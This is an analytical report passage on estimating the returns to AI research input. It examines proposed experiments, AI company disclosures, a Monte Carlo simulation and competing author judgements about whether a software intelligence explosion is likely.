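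The trial would need fewer researchers if the models were further apart on the index. A gain of 15% per index point would sustain acceleration if r is 1. Detecting that gain between two models one point apart would take 386 researchers per group, assuming individual researchers vary as much as the teams above. With models five points apart, and the same gain from each point, it would take 16 per group.

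Even the direction of the effect can be surprising. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Those tools are now obsolete, but the result is a reason to measure the effect again with each generation of models instead of assuming it.

### Retraining old and new methods at several scales

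The experiments described so far would improve estimates of how progress responds to research input. Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments, which would improve the measure of progress. A company could take its training methods from, say, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and use each to train models with several amounts of compute. Comparing the methods at one fixed amount of compute gives the efficiency growth that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

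The cost depends almost entirely on the largest runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. A run of 10^24 operations then costs about $1.7 million, and one run for each of the four methods costs about $7 million in total. Each run would use ten million times the compute of the largest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. At 10^26 operations, closer to the scale of recent leading models, the four runs would cost about $700 million, and each method may need several attempts to find good settings. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could afford a test at the frontier.

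Runs at a range of smaller scales would still show whether the advantage of newer methods keeps growing with compute. If the trend is smooth up to 10^24 operations, extrapolating it a hundredfold is much safer than extrapolating more than a hundred-thousandfold, as existing estimates require.

Retraining could also separate out the contribution of data if the company trained the old method on new data and the new method on old data. Ho and Whitfill say they would consider an explosion less likely if better data turned out to explain most of the progress. But retraining provides information only about the growth of efficiency, which is the numerator of r, and not about research input. It is also hard to extend to post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

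### Asking research managers

The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is a survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

Suppose a manager answers 15%, 25% and 50%. The last answer implies a λ of 0.58. Gains of 15% and 25% compound to 44%, and the manager expects more than that from doubling both, so σ is below 1, at about 0.6. If the last answer had been 44%, σ would be 1. A six-point difference in a guess about a hypothetical can therefore change the conclusion about whether compute will eventually hold back automated research.

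There is some reason to doubt that managers can be so precise. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

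A common error is for managers to exaggerate every gain in the same proportion on a log scale. This would make the estimate of λ too high but would not change the estimates of σ or the weight of compute. The survey is therefore better suited to comparing staff with compute than to measuring λ. None of the three questions concerns β.

### The records companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that AI companies could realistically share. The table shows the items most relevant to r and the main question each would leave open.

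| Data | What it would improve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of efficiency, g_A | How far gains depend on scale |
| Efficiency at several training scales | g_A for fixed hardware | Progress in post-training |
| Staff by role and seniority | Growth of research labour | The contribution of outside researchers |
| Spending on experimental compute, by research area and year | Weight and growth of compute | Whether labour can replace it |
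| Spending on inference for research | Weight and growth of AI labour | The value of a more capable model |
| Total research spending, with a price index | A second estimate of g_I | Whether progress attracted the spending |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Extent of automation | The effect on overall progress |

Each company would have to construct its own price index, since it alone knows what it pays for chips and researchers.

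Even perfect records would mainly improve the ratio estimator, and would rarely be enough to separate λ from β.

### What companies have disclosed since

The list appeared on 15 September 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the US public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra, a site that collects data on private companies, puts the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, compared with $4.4 billion a year earlier.

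That is a 4.3-fold increase, but the total includes both research and serving customers. Epoch AI earlier used press reports to put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and about $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took about 60%. If that share stayed the same, research compute also grew 4.3-fold. If it fell to 40% as the number of customers rose, research compute grew 2.9-fold.

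This missing figure can move r across the threshold. With a compute weight of 0.67 and staff growth of 0.85 log points a year, as at OpenAI, and efficiency growth of 1.1, r is 0.88 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. Anthropic's compute weight is also uncertain, because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

Spending on compute can also rise because prices rise. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a lower profit margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. Part of the increase in spending therefore bought no additional compute, and an analyst who uses dollars to measure compute will overstate the growth in input and underestimate r.

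Much of the other information exists but is confidential. METR saw some of it for its assessment of Anthropic, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, but could redact any non-public information from METR's review of that report.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment, that the details could help other developers, applies to some items on the list more than others. A table of spending by research area would show competitors which ideas a company considers promising, while a single growth rate for experimental compute would reveal far less. An auditor with access to the records could publish only an estimate of r and its interval, although readers would have to trust the auditor's choices about lags, weights and the measure of efficiency.

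Chan and colleagues do not expect voluntary disclosure to be enough, since the companies that publish such indicators do so incompletely and unevenly. They also find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. They want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and independent auditors, and to pay for outside organisations to develop the measurements. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets, but researchers outside those organisations could not check the estimates.

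## How much uncertainty remains

Every step in estimating r can introduce an error, and most of these errors do not shrink as the record gets longer. The table gives an example of each from the worked cases in earlier sections. Some of those cases use assumed inputs, so the actual errors may be smaller or larger.

| Problem | Effect on the estimate of r | Example of the size | Would more data of the same kind help? |
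|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of progress measure | Either way | 0.47 to 2.68, for yearly gains from 1.5-fold to 10-fold | No |
| Leaving out academic research | Too low if it grew more slowly | 1.28 instead of 1.90 | No |
| Leaving out experimental compute | Too high | 1.29 instead of 0.96 | No |
| Leaving out growing AI labour | Too high | 1.28 instead of 0.85 | No |
| Few, noisy observations | Either way | 0.53 to 1.12 for Stockfish | Yes |
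| A recent speed-up in research input | Too low | 0.52 instead of 1, after three years | Only once growth is steady |
| Funding that follows progress | Either way | 1.29 or 0.33 instead of 1 | No |
| Algorithms that work better at scale | Too high for fixed hardware | 1.03 instead of 0.56 | No |
| Applying the return to all inputs when only labour can grow | Too high | 0.96 instead of 0.32 | No |

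Because r is a ratio, corrections to it multiply. Efficiency growth of 1.10 log points a year and staff growth of 0.86 give an r of 1.28. Counting experimental compute multiplies r by 0.75, and leaving out gains that depended on growing compute multiplies it by about 0.54, which together lower it to 0.52. Using the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates for all of training multiplies r by 2.1, and including academic research multiplies it by about 1.5. Without the first two corrections, these would raise r from 1.28 to 4.0.

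Making all four corrections gives 1.6, but this estimate is also unreliable. The growth rate of academic research is a guess, and the corrections overlap because the tenfold rate includes gains that depended on scale. An analyst who makes only some of the corrections can put r well above or well below 1.

### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli combines several of these uncertainties in a simulation. Progress accelerates only if the efficiency return and the capability return described earlier both exceed 1. Tadepalli gives each of six inputs a range of plausible values, draws all six at random 200,000 times and calculates both returns for each draw.

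The first three inputs in the table are in log points a year. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear, on average, if researchers learned that input exactly.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | About 0% |
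| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% | 1% |
| Remaining human-only work automated by each doubling of the horizon | 60% | 30–73% | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

The efficiency return has a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and it exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. The capability return has a median of 2.01 and an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and it exceeds 1 in 85% of draws. Its median is well below the 3.45 that the central values give because the ranges for the last two inputs extend further below their central values than above them.

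Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Only the capability return does so in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The efficiency return is therefore more likely than the capability return to fail to exceed 1, and it is the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

The rate of efficiency growth matters most because the efficiency return is so close to the threshold. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the uncertainty. Another 31% would disappear only if researchers knew both efficiency growth and the other inputs. For example, a middling rate of efficiency growth is enough for an explosion if research input grew slowly, but not if it grew quickly.

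This ranking covers only the inputs in the model. Experimental compute is not one of them, although the upper end of the range for research input comes from a calculation that includes it. The simulation therefore cannot show how much it would help to have better evidence on compute bottlenecks. Such evidence might matter as much as a better measure of efficiency.

### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

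The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It would be a probability only if those ranges described how likely each value is and the model were correct.

Other published values for the inputs change the result greatly. If research input grew by 1.15 log points a year, the rate when experimental compute is included, the efficiency return would exceed 1 in about 29% of draws, so an explosion could occur in at most that share. If the central rate of efficiency growth were instead Epoch AI's tenfold a year, with the same proportional spread, the efficiency return would exceed 1 in about 99% of draws.

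The model also simplifies AI research in ways that could make its estimated probability of an explosion too high or too low. It always leaves some tasks that only people can do, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient at that task. These two simplifications may make the estimate too low, whereas ignoring experimental compute may make it too high.

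The two conditions determine whether progress would eventually accelerate with fixed hardware and a fixed human workforce, but not when acceleration would start or how far it would go. Even a correct estimate in place of the 49% would therefore not be the chance of an explosion by a particular year.

### How useful AI must be at each value of r

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already help researchers enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

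r × (rise in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 converts efficiency into index points, and an r of 1 gives the earlier 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 0.087 log points, or about 9%, per index point.

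The comparison between 15% and 9% holds only for an r of 1. The table applies the same condition to other estimates of r.

| r | Origin of the estimate | Required rise per index point (log points) | Required gain over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | Training gains at fixed compute | 0.27 | 81-fold |
| 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.16 | 13-fold |
| 1.00 | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.15 | 12-fold |
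| 1.28 | Staff growth and a threefold yearly gain | 0.12 | 6.8-fold |
| 1.90 | Papers on language models | 0.08 | 3.7-fold |
| 2.68 | Staff growth and a tenfold yearly gain | 0.06 | 2.5-fold |

The required gain equals the reported fourfold gain when r is about 1.8 (1.7 using the rounded figure of 9%). If r is higher, the same evidence implies that acceleration is already self-sustaining. Two of the published estimates in the table exceed this threshold.

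The fourfold gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a twofold gain would require an r of about 3.6. Total research effort also depends on experiments, not just engineers' productivity. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, a fourfold gain for engineers adds only 0.029 log points of research effort per index point, and r would have to exceed 5.3.

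On the other hand, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful. If the first eight index points had no effect on engineers and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 0.17 log points per index point, just above the threshold for an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak but getting stronger.

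Chan and colleagues cite this work when they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. But elsewhere they use central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, and at 1.9 a fourfold gain is enough to reach the threshold. Their statement therefore requires either an r below 1.9 or a smaller productivity gain than Anthropic's engineers reported.

### What the published intervals leave out

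Most published intervals describe sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having few or noisy observations. They usually leave out uncertainty about whether the analyst measured the right things or chose the right model.

For example, a log-normal curve fitted to the estimate from papers on language models, which has a central value of 1.89 and a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, puts about 97% of the probability above 1. But Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed experimental compute divides every value by three, which leaves only about 8% of the probability above 1.

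An analyst who considered both calculations equally plausible would put the probability at about 53%. More years of paper counts would narrow both curves but not show which calculation is right. To decide between them, an analyst needs to know how well researchers can make progress without extra compute.

Tadepalli's interval includes more sources of uncertainty, but it understates the disagreement between the four estimates of efficiency growth behind it. These range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year, and the simulation averages their error margins without accounting for the gaps between their central values. If each draw instead used one estimate, chosen at random in proportion to its weight, the 95% interval for the efficiency return would widen from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.07–3.1. The share of draws above 1 would hardly change, at about 57%.

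Some authors widen the range themselves to account for uncertainty about proxies and models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust an estimate for computer vision five times to reach a central r of 1.2. They then set a range from a third of that value to three times it, 0.4 to 3.6, by judgement rather than statistical calculation.

A rough calculation suggests this range is reasonable. Erdil and colleagues' interval for computer vision extends about 1.7-fold on either side of its median. If each of the five adjustments could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and all these errors are independent, the combined interval extends about 2.8-fold on either side. Perfect data on computer vision would only reduce that to 2.5-fold, because most of the uncertainty comes from the adjustments.

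Uncertainty about r also makes it hard to forecast when an explosion would happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies a mathematical model to one of the intervals that Chan and colleagues cite, 0.73 to 2.09. If the possible values of r extend down to the threshold, the average waiting time is infinite, even counting only cases in which an explosion occurs.

Acceleration is extremely slow when λ is only slightly larger than β. If efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, the law of motion implies that it becomes infinite after 1.4 years if λ − β is 0.39, after about 14 years if it is 0.04, and after 135 years if it is 0.004. The probability of waiting longer than a given time falls only in inverse proportion to that time, which is too slow for the average wait to be finite. The random timing of individual discoveries matters much less, because the probability of a long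 delay from this source falls exponentially with the length of the delay.

Physical limits would stop real software from following these paths to the end. An average date for an explosion is therefore a poor summary of such a forecast. A median date, or the probability of acceleration within a stated period, is more informative.

### How authors reach different judgements from the same evidence

Chan and colleagues keep Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and conclude that these "suggest radical acceleration after full automation". They add that the uncertainty is substantial and that their forecast assumes no other bottlenecks emerge. According to their supplementary materials, growing compute probably makes the estimates too high, while leaving out post-training probably makes them too low. Chan and colleagues do not quantify either error or adjust the estimates.

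This is enough to support their main argument that governments should prepare because an explosion is possible and the stakes are high. That argument does not require r to be above 1 with any particular probability. Their forecast of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half is much more sensitive to the errors they list.

Ho and Whitfill draw a more cautious conclusion from their own estimates. At face value, they write, an explosion seems "quite plausible" and is at least hard to rule out. Correcting for fixed compute puts every estimate below 1, but they doubt both the data and the model, so they do not conclude that an explosion is unlikely. They think little more can be learned from existing data and that experiments would help more, though they do not expect experiments to settle the question.

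Davidson and Houlden turn each known problem into a numerical adjustment. They treat all values of r between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, which they round to about 60%. Their method lets readers change an adjustment and see how the result changes.

To account for more efficient training also producing more capable AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, which would make the probability that r exceeds 1 51%. Studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, which would make it 68%. Removing the doubtful correction for growing hardware would raise the probability to about 84%.

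The three groups disagree most about how to account for experimental compute. Chan and colleagues treat it as a separate possible bottleneck and leave r unchanged. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, and Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two-thirds. If r starts at the language-model estimate of 1.9, these choices give 1.9, 1.4 and 0.63 respectively.

Davidson and Houlden's one-quarter reduction in r looks small for their own model, which gives labour and compute equal weight. In that model, the reduction is correct only if experimental compute grew a third as fast as the research workforce. If both grew at the same rate, r should fall by half. Their final estimate would then be about 0.8, and the probability that r exceeds 1 would be about 40%.

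They justify the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Those models have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies cannot run many more of these experiments than before. But extra researchers may be unable to replace the experiments, so the argument for a higher r also supports a tighter compute bottleneck.

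Davidson and Houlden also give a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. This is close to their probability that r exceeds 1 only by coincidence. They assume that full automation immediately makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and they attribute half of recent AI progress to software. If software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year, it would amount to four years of overall progress without any further acceleration. This forecast therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which they base on surveys, thought experiments and a simple economic model.

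Other forecasters have estimated the chance of acceleration without calculating r. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which participants estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. These forecasts predate METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the same people might now give higher figures. The forecasts also cover acceleration from any cause, including more hardware, so they are only indirect evidence about whether r is above 1.
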